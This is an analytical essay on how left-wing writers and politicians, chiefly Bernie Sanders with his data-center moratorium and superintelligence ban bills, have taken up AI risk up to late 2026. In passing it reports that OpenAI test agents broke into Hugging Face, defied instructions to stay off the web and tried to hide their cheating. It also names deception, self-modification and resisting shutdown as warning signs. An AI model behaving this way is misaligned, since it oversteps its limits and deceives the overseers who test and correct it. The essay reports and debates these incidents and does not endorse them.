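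### Kagan-Kans and his critics

In a February 2026 essay in Transformer, Kagan-Kans quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 to show that left-wing magazines had settled on the autocomplete view. He compared them to conservatives who used to dismiss climate change because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. In both cases, he argued, people treat a description of how something works as proof that it can't matter much. He partly blamed academia, because the researchers who expect the fastest progress have mostly left for industry.

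The comparison is fair to writers who infer from "it predicts words" that AI can't do much, but not to those who point to profits and productivity, where the evidence supports them.

Gita Jackson answered Kagan-Kans a few days later in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Kagan-Kans had written that next-word prediction stops being simple when a model does it trillions of times. Jackson replied that it is "still exactly as simple as it sounds", and that chatbots often miscount the Rs in "strawberry". The first point fails because simple steps can add up to something complicated, as they do in evolution. The miscounting happens because models receive text in fragments rather than letters, so this odd weakness is poor evidence about their other abilities.

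Jackson is more persuasive about politics. She says the leftists she knows love high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and that they ask whether AI will improve their lives and livelihoods, as they would of any technology. People can object to AI on these grounds even if it is useful. A historian who commented on Kagan-Kans's essay made a similar point about universities, where the worry is that students use AI before they have learned to do the work themselves.

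Kagan-Kans's sharpest criticism is that the left calls AI useless and also warns that it will replace workers, a picture he found "practically Cubist". The two claims are consistent, because an employer can replace workers with a tool that does their job badly. As Doctorow puts it, the AI can't do your job, but a salesman can persuade your boss that it can. Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) describes billboards in San Francisco that urge employers to stop hiring humans. In Doctorow's example, a hospital saves money at once and the harm to patients comes later. The LPE Project adds that some companies quietly rehired people they claimed to have replaced, and that others blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

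This answer is sound, but it covers only bad tools. Doctorow concedes that AI that could do people's jobs would still be a problem, but says little about what to do about it. Employment data can't yet show whether employers are buying tools that can do the job or tools that can't. In August 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, which could result from either kind of tool. The finding fits poorly with Doctorow's claim that technology companies most want to replace their senior programmers.

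Kagan-Kans also accused the left of using the bubble as an excuse to do nothing. That is unfair to the n+1 editors, who proposed handwritten exams and union contracts, and to Doctorow, who wants people to burst the bubble as soon as they can. It is a fairer criticism of what they leave out, because none of their proposals would restrain an AI system that turned out to be dangerous.

Doctorow deliberately leaves this out. He calls AI safety "nonsense" and compares expecting a word-guessing program to become sentient to expecting a racehorse to give birth to a locomotive. He also argues that AI safety can't hurt AI companies, since none of them plans to make money by turning people into paperclips, so a ban would cost them nothing. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review by a longtime admirer, disputes his cynicism about the AI safety movement.

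In his argument about cost, Doctorow overlooks that many people in AI safety want to stop companies from training more powerful models, which are what investors are paying for. If he is right that the bubble depends on a promise of growth, a pause on training those models would burst it faster than almost any other law.

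## Progressive politicians, from job loss to a superintelligence ban, 2023 to 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a pause of that kind and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He had started with a complaint more familiar on the left, that the owners of AI would get richer while workers lost their jobs. He kept making that complaint, but in little more than a year the risk of losing control of AI went from something he mentioned in passing in interviews to his central argument.

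His earlier record on AI was short. In 2023 he co-sponsored a bill by Senator Edward Markey to prevent AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. In March 2024 he introduced a bill for a 32-hour work week at full pay, arguing that workers should share the gains from automation. In July 2025 he told the technology site Gizmodo that knowledgeable people feared AI could escape human control. He called this the "doomsday scenario" but attributed the worry to others. His next major publication on AI was about jobs.

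### A forecast of 97 million lost jobs

Sanders's staff on the Senate committee for health, education and labor published the report on October 6, 2025. They warned that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, a figure Sanders rounded to nearly 100 million. The estimate included 89 percent of fast-food and counter jobs, 64 percent of accountants' jobs and 40 percent of registered nurses' jobs.

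The staff got these percentages by having ChatGPT go through federal descriptions of occupations and estimate how much of each one machines could take over. They then multiplied each percentage by the number of people employed in that occupation. About 3.7 million Americans work in fast-food and counter jobs, for example, so 89 percent comes to about 3.3 million jobs.

The multiplication is correct, but the 89 percent is ChatGPT's estimate rather than a measurement. ChatGPT has no data about the next decade, and a different prompt or a newer model could easily have produced another figure. The method also assumes that employers will stop paying people for work a machine could do, although employers have to consider the machine's price, the law and what customers will accept. The total, which would be about six in ten American jobs, is best read as a guess about what might become technically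 possible.

The report recommended a shorter work week, seats for workers on company boards and a tax on companies that replace people with machines, none of which would restrain a dangerous AI system. These remedies don't depend on its estimate of job losses, since someone who expected five million lost jobs could support all of them.

### From data centers to the future of humanity

On December 16, 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers, saying democracy needed time to catch up with the technology. This was his first proposal to slow AI itself rather than just share out its profits.

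Sanders brought these arguments together in a Senate speech on February 25, 2026. He described AI and robotics as the start of the most profound technological revolution in history (Congressional Record, 2026). According to *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech* (Gairola, 2026), he repeated the figure of nearly 100 million jobs, warned of existential risks and again asked for a halt to data centers.

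A month later Sanders put the moratorium into a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York as his partner in the House. It would forbid companies to build or upgrade AI data centers until Congress passed laws to keep AI products from harming working families, civil rights and "the future of humanity". It would also block exports of advanced chips to any country that didn't have both laws against AI's existential risks and laws to protect workers. Hardly any country has both, so as written the bill could cut off most American allies as well as China.

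The bill's opening findings show how far Sanders's case had moved since October. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, starts with Elon Musk, gives his wealth as $826.6 billion, and quotes him saying that AI will replace all jobs and that building it is like "summoning the demon". The draft text published by Sanders's Senate office (2026) quotes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter at length, and then the call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a prohibition on superintelligence. Sanders, a democratic socialist, was citing a pause letter that many left-wing critics had dismissed as hype.

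On April 29 Sanders held a panel where American and Chinese scientists discussed the danger, partly as an answer to people who say the United States can't slow down because China won't. The panel showed that some Chinese scientists share the fear and will say so in public. They don't decide Chinese policy, though, so it could not show that their government would accept a limit.

In June, Sanders returned to the issue of ownership with a bill to give the public a half stake in the country's largest AI companies. His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the companies would transfer the shares through a one-time tax. Sanders defended this by saying that AI "was not created out of thin air", an argument close to Marx's about the shared knowledge that firms get free of charge. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000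 a Month* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year.

The payments in that headline would require a much bigger fund. At a 5 percent annual return, $7 trillion would yield $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 per American. Paying that much every month at the same rate of return would require a fund about twelve times as large.

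Sanders makes the same argument for the moratorium and the fund. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a statement from his office, he objects to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of the economy, democracy and humanity. An executive who can replace thousands of workers can also expose everyone to a dangerous machine, in both cases without the consent of the people affected. Sanders can therefore address both job loss and extinction, while many of the people who argued about the 2023 letters thought they had to choose between them.

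But public ownership would not by itself make AI controllable, and the fund would give every American a financial reason to let the companies grow. Sanders can reply that half the shares would give the public half the votes, which it could use to slow the companies down, but voters who had come to rely on the payments might not want that.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

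On September 23, 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, next introduced a bill they had written to ban artificial superintelligence. MeriTalk (2026) dates the introduction to September 3, but that day's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out. Between the press release and the bill's introduction, Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.

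The definition of superintelligence narrowed during those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the word to any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains". The bill that Congress received also uses the narrower definition. Stan (2026), who read the bill, gives its wording as "most domains or tasks" in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

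Under both versions, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government. The later version adds the destruction of humanity to this criterion.

The ban would be permanent. The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, defined, according to Stan, as systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

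The department would have a seat in the cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown. If anyone built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A court could dissolve companies that broke it, a penalty the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide, and the government could use export controls to slow countries that refused.

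Congress already had milder bills to consider. On the day Sanders and Casar announced theirs, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish standards for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams points out that companies could ignore those standards.

### Whether the ban would cover systems that already exist

A ban on superintelligence is much easier to support if no such system exists than if the ban would shut down products that millions of people use. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might be AGI. The table applies each of the bill's tests to that month's AI systems.

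| Test | What it covers | Systems of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, as announced on September 3 | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Probably covers the best models |
| Superintelligence, as introduced on September 23 | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks | Depends on which humans and which domains |
| Power to destroy or disempower humanity | Could plan and carry it out | No known system |
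| Precursor characteristics | Helps design weapons of mass destruction, deceives people or modifies itself | Covers several on a literal reading |
| Advanced AI | Trained with at least 10^25 operations | Covers dozens |

The September 3 wording was too broad for its purpose, and the sponsors were right to change it. By then the best models could do advanced mathematics, write software, translate, and summarize legal documents at least as well as most people, which is a broad range of tasks by any ordinary meaning.

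The bill doesn't specify which humans a model should be compared with. Suppose the department divides human thinking into 20 domains and finds that a model beats the average adult in 12 of them and a good professional in 5. The model would be illegal if the standard is the average adult, whom it exceeds in 60 percent of domains, but legal if the standard is a good professional, whom it exceeds in 25 percent. The choice of domains matters just as much, since any current model would look closer to superintelligence on a list with many entries for mathematics and programming than on one with many entries for managing people or running a long project. GPT-6 Astra would probably be legal by the professional standard, because OpenAI's agents still needed human help with more than half of the longer tasks they completed.

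Nobody can directly test whether a system could overthrow a government, so the department would have to rely on earlier signs. Casar pointed reporters to what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify its own functions.

Roll Call describes systems with these characteristics as banned too, while Stan calls the ability to self-modify a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference is large because a flat ban on systems that can deceive people would have applied at once to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which Axios reports tried to hide their cheating. It might also apply to any chatbot that can write a convincing lie on request. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as deceiving testers about a safety matter without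 being told to.

The pause has a clearer threshold, 10^25 operations, and it is low. California's SB 1047 started at 10^26, ten times as many. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and by June 2025 it had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. The pause would therefore stop companies from training even a new model that used as much computation as GPT-4. It would affect companies right away, while the ban would probably affect none until the department decided what "human" and "most" meant.

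### China, enforcement and the power of the new department

President Trump objects to limits on AI on the grounds that the country that wins the race wins everything. Even some people who want limits don't want the United States to stop first. If American laboratories were nine months ahead and paused for a year, Chinese laboratories that kept working could overtake them.

Sanders answered in an Associated Press interview, published in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. He recalled that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist. "I think we can do that again now," he said. The comparison supports a treaty better than his bill. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that both sides would destroy a whole class of missiles and allow inspections, and neither destroyed its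 missiles first. Sanders's pause would begin in the United States whatever China did.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a fair objection to voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address the possibility that China would race ahead. The sponsors could give a better reply by pointing to their own bill. The pause is temporary, so Congress could lift it if China did race ahead, and export controls on chips would slow China in the meantime. A country that has already stopped may also be more believable when it asks another to stop. Still, these replies depend on a guess about how the Chinese government would behave.

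Enforcing the pause within the United States would be feasible at first. An AI chip of the kind companies used in 2024 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. With 10,000 of them, a company would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. That many chips use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, and a handful of companies sell them.

The difficulty grows with time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years after the law passed, a company could get the same result with an eighth of the operations, well below the threshold. The department would have to keep lowering the limit, and more universities and small companies would need charters each time.

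If a company built a superintelligence, the government could dissolve the company and imprison its managers, but neither penalty would shut down a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. To prevent this, the bill relies on development plans, inspections and the precursor rules, which matter more than the prison terms that made the headlines.

In *Bernie Sanders Uses AI Extinction Fears to Push for Government Regulation*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Chastain (2026) argues that Sanders's rules could strengthen the technology monopolies he opposes. This argument has some merit. A pause on training would leave existing models in place and stop new competitors from training better ones, and charters would cost a small company proportionally more than Google. But the largest companies have spent the most on the systems the bill would stop, and could surely find a cheaper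 way to protect themselves from competitors. A rule that starts at 10^25 operations would also not affect most start-ups.

Reason, which worries more about the state, attacked the fund bill as government ownership plus a new regulatory regime. A department that could license or dissolve AI companies would go further. Sanders usually answers by asking whether people would rather trust billionaires. That is a reply to someone who wants no regulation, but it doesn't show that the department would use its power well. The president would choose its head, and in September Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams. An administration that held this view could staff the department with its friends, approve a few loose rules and declare the pause over. The sponsors also don't say in their summaries whether the ban would apply to the military,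 which has its own reasons to want powerful AI.

Some people who agree about the danger have kept their distance for such reasons. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Several people inside the industry endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself. Scholz thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current course. Workers rarely support a law that could dissolve their employers, and such support is hard to explain as advertising.

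### Other American progressives

Casar, a former labor organizer, speaks about AI much as Sanders does. He complains that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and he worries about both rogue AI and "the wrong humans" who might use it. He also takes care not to sound hostile to technology. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

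Ocasio-Cortez co-sponsored the moratorium but gave different reasons for it. In the joint announcement she mentioned immigration agents who use AI to watch Americans, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and rising electricity bills. At a House hearing in November 2025 she had warned that an AI bubble could threaten the economy as the housing bubble did in 2008. Her bill's findings quote predictions of catastrophe, so she evidently did not object to them, but she did not rely on them. A data-center moratorium can unite the two positions because it addresses both electricity bills and more powerful models. Some unions support it for reasons like hers, but the building trades oppose it.

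Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut was among the first to warn of destruction by AI. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese hackers had used its model Claude to carry out an attack, Murphy wrote online that AI would "destroy us" sooner than people thought unless regulating it became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, told him that companies seeking favorable regulation were manipulating him. Murphy's warning went much further than his legislation at that point. He had recently co-sponsored a bill to keep AI companions away from children.

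As a member of the New York State Assembly, Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act. The version that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have stopped a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker law. Bores, a computer scientist, doesn't call for dissolving companies, yet he alarmed the industry more than most politicians who do, perhaps because his more modest bill had a chance of passing. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future, a political fund with money from Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made him its first target.

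Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because he feared it would hurt small businesses and innovation. By September 2026 he was the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and he told Roll Call that the country urgently needed an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Sanders's appeal to Reagan leaves out inspections. But Khanna's proposal would let both countries keep developing AI, and would suit someone who thinks the danger lies in carelessness rather than in superintelligence itself.

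Soon after becoming mayor of New York in January 2026, the democratic socialist Zohran Mamdani said he would shut down a city chatbot that had told business owners they could break the law, for instance by taking their workers' tips. A mayor could end this present harm on his own authority and save money by doing so, but no mayor can ban superintelligence, so the decision doesn't show what Mamdani thinks about existential risk from AI.

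### Left politicians in Britain and Europe

In Britain, the closest counterpart to Sanders's bill is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk, wrote it. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the draft would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict its precursors, and have the government start negotiating an international agreement.

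Like the American bill, Sobel's puts a ban at home first and a treaty later. Britain would lose less from a ban than the United States would, since few of the leading companies apart from Google DeepMind do their main work in Britain, but for the same reason a British ban would do little for the world's safety without a treaty. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but two years after it won the election, its government had not introduced a bill to do that.

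Politicians in the European Union got binding rules earlier by asking for less. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. In April 2023 he and several colleagues published a reply to the pause letter. They thought parts of the letter were alarmist but agreed that very powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked for a world summit and rules written specifically for such systems.

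The AI Act and Sanders's bill both set a threshold of 10^25 operations. Under the Act, a developer that exceeds it must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the risks. Under Sanders's bill, the same developer would have to stop. Benifei's approach has the advantage of being law, while Sanders's would protect people even if the developer's own assessment was wrong.

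### After the November elections

Sanders returned to the Senate floor on December 2, 2026, and declared AI a "national emergency". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can formally declare one, so the phrase had no legal effect.

The speech shows how Sanders's priorities had changed since the staff report. He mentioned jobs early on, but described the threat as "the possible loss of many millions of jobs", according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. That is vaguer than ChatGPT's figure of 97 million and much easier to defend. He said his greatest concern was what advanced AI might do to the future of the human race. He quoted Hinton, Bengio and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and had said, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill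 all humans!"

Sanders relied heavily on these experts. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* quotes him as saying, "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts." But he overstated how much they agree. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes him saying that most scientists believe AI could soon become smarter than people, but their forecasts differ by decades. His argument doesn't require most scientists to agree on this. He said that if a toy might injure children, people would expect the government to act, and that he would "rather be safe than sorry".

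According to Common Dreams, Sanders brought up the billionaires in this speech too, arguing that anyone who dismisses him as an alarmist is relying on "the decency, the honesty" of men like Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. Anthropic had just announced that it was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control. In September Sanders had complained that no company had taken meaningful steps to honor its promises to pause. The announcement weakens that complaint, but Anthropic could reverse its decision next month, and the decision doesn't bind its competitors as a law would.

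Sanders could point to two results from the midterm elections a month earlier. Democrats, with whom he votes, won control of the Senate, so they will decide which hearings and votes take place from January 2027. Voters also approved 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centers, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Giella also cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their area, and a Politico poll in which about two in three saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

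Sanders called the votes "an unmistakable message". They clearly show opposition to data centers, but measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry, so 46 wins out of 47 don't represent the whole country. People can also vote against a data center because of noise, water or their electricity bill. In another poll, co-run by the Associated Press, 53 percent were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 percent a year before. The Politico result is closer to the question of extinction, though people who call a risk moderate may not want to shut down an industry over it.

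Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, because unfinished bills expire with the old Congress. He and Casar said in September that it should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers. Even then, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so he would need Republican votes. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him, the ban can't become law before 2029.

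The new majority could still call AI executives to testify under oath and attach smaller rules to spending bills. Progressives also want to make the ban an issue in the 2028 presidential campaign, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. Several possible candidates already had their own plans, but Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California proposed regulation and oversight, not a ban.

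The local restrictions on data centers don't need Trump's signature, so they will have an effect sooner than anything Sanders has introduced. But a company that can't build in one county may build in the next.

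## The dispute on the left since the summer of 2026

Sanders and Casar announced their ban at the end of a bad summer for the AI companies. In July and August 2026, several disclosed that AI agents being tested had entered outside organizations' computer systems. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, said he was leaving Anthropic because both companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

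Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* calls it odd that a junior researcher set off a political panic by repeating warnings that Nick Bostrom had published in 2014. The difference is probably that no AI agent had broken into anything when Bostrom wrote. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, backed Coxon the same day and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable".

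In 2025 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future, according to Transformer. That was no longer true by the autumn of 2026. Jacobin alone published four articles on the dangers of AI between September 8 and 24, and their writers disagreed with one another.

### Whether an AI agent can have goals

Richard Seymour, a British socialist author, wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. He was more careful in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), where he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He argued that the warnings can help the companies without anyone lying, because researchers who fear a catastrophe decide that conscientious people like themselves should build AI before worse people do. "The risk is the justification," Seymour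 writes. This account fits the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well, but it doesn't fit Coxon, who quit, or Anthropic's later decision to halt its most advanced work, at least while the halt lasts.

Seymour's main argument is that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, it is a fixed function that runs when someone uses it, and researchers who speak of its goals are describing a regular pattern in its output. He accuses people who predict doom of treating this description as a cause, as if one "goal" could produce others, such as staying switched on or gathering resources.

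A chess program is a counterexample. It wants nothing, yet it guards its queen without being separately programmed to, because its search finds that keeping the queen leads to more wins. Experiments are needed to show how far language models plan like this outside games. Seymour is more persuasive when he says that an AI system would have to get from such aims to eliminating humanity through "some obscure process", since no experiment has shown that step.

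Seymour also disputes what happened at Hugging Face. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his article, reports his view that the agents did what OpenAI had set them up to do, because OpenAI had given them tools and relaxed their safeguards for the test. Leigh Phillips, writing in Jacobin a day after Seymour, says that the agents defied explicit instructions to stay off the web. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI had prepared the agents for a simulated attack but had not chosen Hugging Face as a target. The extinction argument depends only on the second fact, that a system can pursue an assigned task by means its makers did not choose.

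Seymour thinks the companies exaggerate their scientific results too. His example is OpenAI's claim that thousands of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. He objects that the agents built on results by two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, that the work had not been peer reviewed, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute still considered the problem unsolved. Those were good reasons to wait before accepting the claim, but mathematics turned out to be a poor field in which to look for hype. Two months later, a computer check verified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked out with Claude.

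Nathan Robinson was less dismissive but still puzzled. "What's the mechanism?" he asked on X, wondering whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory to make a deadly virus. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he had worried that a person might use AI to engineer a virus, which is part of the answer. An AI system that could pay or deceive people would not need a robot. His post emphasized "literally everyone", which makes his question harder to answer, because a pandemic could kill a great many people and still leave survivors. People who warn of extinction often don't address this difference.

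### Two essays in Common Dreams

The progressive news site Common Dreams published opposing essays on the same incidents. One writer noted that the companies were disclosing their accidents while courting stock market investors at valuations near a trillion dollars, and concluded that "a rogue agent doubles as a press release". The sequence of events doesn't fit this theory. By OpenAI's account, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. In October, Altman ruled out a share listing that year. A company that wanted the publicity would presumably have announced the break-in itself and sold shares while the publicity lasted.

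More interestingly, the same writer argues that people imagine a superintelligence as cunning and ruthless because they have watched HAL 9000 and Skynet, and because the clever people who ran empires and corporations behaved that way. The writer calls the nightmare "a portrait of the boardroom with the clock speed turned up". That may well be true of the films, but the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources doesn't depend on the machine behaving like its owners.

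The other writer, who has spent most of a lifetime in antiwar and anticolonial movements, considered AI a secondary issue until the break-ins. In Common Dreams, this writer calls the uncontrolled race to build AI the most urgent threat humanity faces, because it could create risks that "make every other victory impossible to sustain". According to the essay, the incidents did not prove that AI was conscious or plotting against anyone, and did not need to. The writer also asks whom an aligned system would be aligned with, since one that perfectly obeyed a dictator or a profit-seeking company could be terrible for everybody else.

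Both essays address that last question. The two writers think the owners of AI have too much power, but they disagree about whether the owners could lose control of what they have built.

### Phillips and Marcetic

The arguments in Phillips's September 17 essay and Branko Marcetic's September 24 essay contradict each other less than either essay contradicts Seymour, although their titles suggest opposite conclusions.

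Phillips thinks the left's doubts are understandable, because people have predicted disasters from overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, tiny self-copying robots and the Large Hadron Collider that never happened. But he argues that false alarms don't rule out a real danger, and he wants socialists to look for evidence of one instead of arguing about the motives of the people giving warnings. He adds that many of those people don't profit from AI, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who fears for the systems that banks depend on, and Britain's AI Security Institute (quoted in the copy of the Jacobin essay on the left-wing site Portside).

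These witnesses support a more modest claim than Coxon's. Bailey was worried about banks, and a banking collapse would leave nearly everyone alive. Phillips himself says a reader can find extinction rather implausible and still conclude that advanced AI is much more dangerous than the skeptics admit. This makes his essay hard to refute, but it also means the essay supports strict security rules more strongly than a permanent ban on superintelligence.

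Marcetic writes in Jacobin that people should find out what happened at Hugging Face and should worry about superintelligence. But he thinks the debate over extinction is beside the point because AI already endangers people by doing its tasks badly.

His best example is from the spring of 2026, when an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot invented components for a nuclear weapons program, and the military prepared to board the ship. Planes were in the air when officials looked into the report and canceled the operation. A source told CNN that AI "almost started a war". Marcetic also blames misplaced trust in AI for some of the killing in Iran and Gaza. He reports that US Central Command staff cut hours of work on targets to minutes and assumed that Maven, an AI tool made by Palantir, would catch any mistakes.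 It did not, and he considers this a major part of how the American military came to kill scores of Iranian schoolgirls.

Phillips fears AI that is too capable, and Marcetic fears AI that isn't capable enough. One can hold both fears, since in a single year a chatbot invented a nuclear cargo for a ship and AI agents broke into a technology company. But the two dangers call for different laws. Requiring officers to verify a chatbot's claims before acting on them would have prevented the mistake about the ship, which a ban on superintelligence would not have done, but it would do little about a superintelligence.

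Marcetic's case also resembles the arguments he sets aside. In both, a chain of unlikely steps deserves attention because the last step would be so terrible. He points out that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten the survival of the species. To use invented figures, if boarding a Chinese ship led to shooting one time in ten, shooting to war one time in ten, and war to a nuclear exchange one time in ten, the chance of a nuclear exchange would be one in a thousand. Marcetic's argument has the advantage that the first step in its chain nearly happened.

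His evidence on education is weaker. He says that 95 percent of college students now have AI write essays or otherwise do their assignments. The article he links to seems to be about students who use AI with their assignments, which could also mean asking it to explain a theorem. It is reasonable to worry that students learn less when a machine does their thinking, but it is hard to see how this endangers the human race, as he suggests it does.

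### Which disagreements are about facts

Seymour disagrees with Phillips mainly about facts. Researchers can test whether models form plans that nobody gave them, and investigators can establish what OpenAI's agents had permission to do. If the evidence went against him, Seymour would have to change his conclusion.

Phillips and Marcetic disagree about what the left should spend its time on, and could still disagree if they accepted every fact in each other's essays. The answer depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can estimate precisely, and partly on where the left has influence. Socialists might reasonably decide that they can get chatbots out of schools but can't get China to sign a treaty.

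The Prospect article makes a third kind of objection, arguing that the real reply to the warnings is to challenge their framing rather than their probabilities, because the AI industry has persuaded the public that only its own people understand the technology. It cites Emily Bender's complaint that the news treats insiders as experts and sets critics apart as skeptics. She has a point, since someone can be very good at training models without being especially able to forecast extinction. But like most of the early replies to the 2023 letters, an objection to the framing leaves open how likely extinction is.

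In his book *Obsolete*, which Jacobin reviewed on September 8, Garrison Lovely argues that the left doesn't have to choose between prioritizing AI's present harms and its possible catastrophes. His "reformer" position holds that both have the same causes: competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. He describes AGI as a machine that produces labor itself, which makes it a subject socialists already know how to discuss. These causes plausibly explain a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself and an agent that escapes a badly run test. They explain less about the Chinese ship, where the military was the customer. Problems with the same causes may also need different remedies, as the different laws for the ship and for superintelligence show.

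### The Pro-Human Assembly

Meanwhile, Sanders was appearing with people most of these writers would avoid. On September 15 he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington hotel, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House strategist, took the stage directly after him. Nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report.

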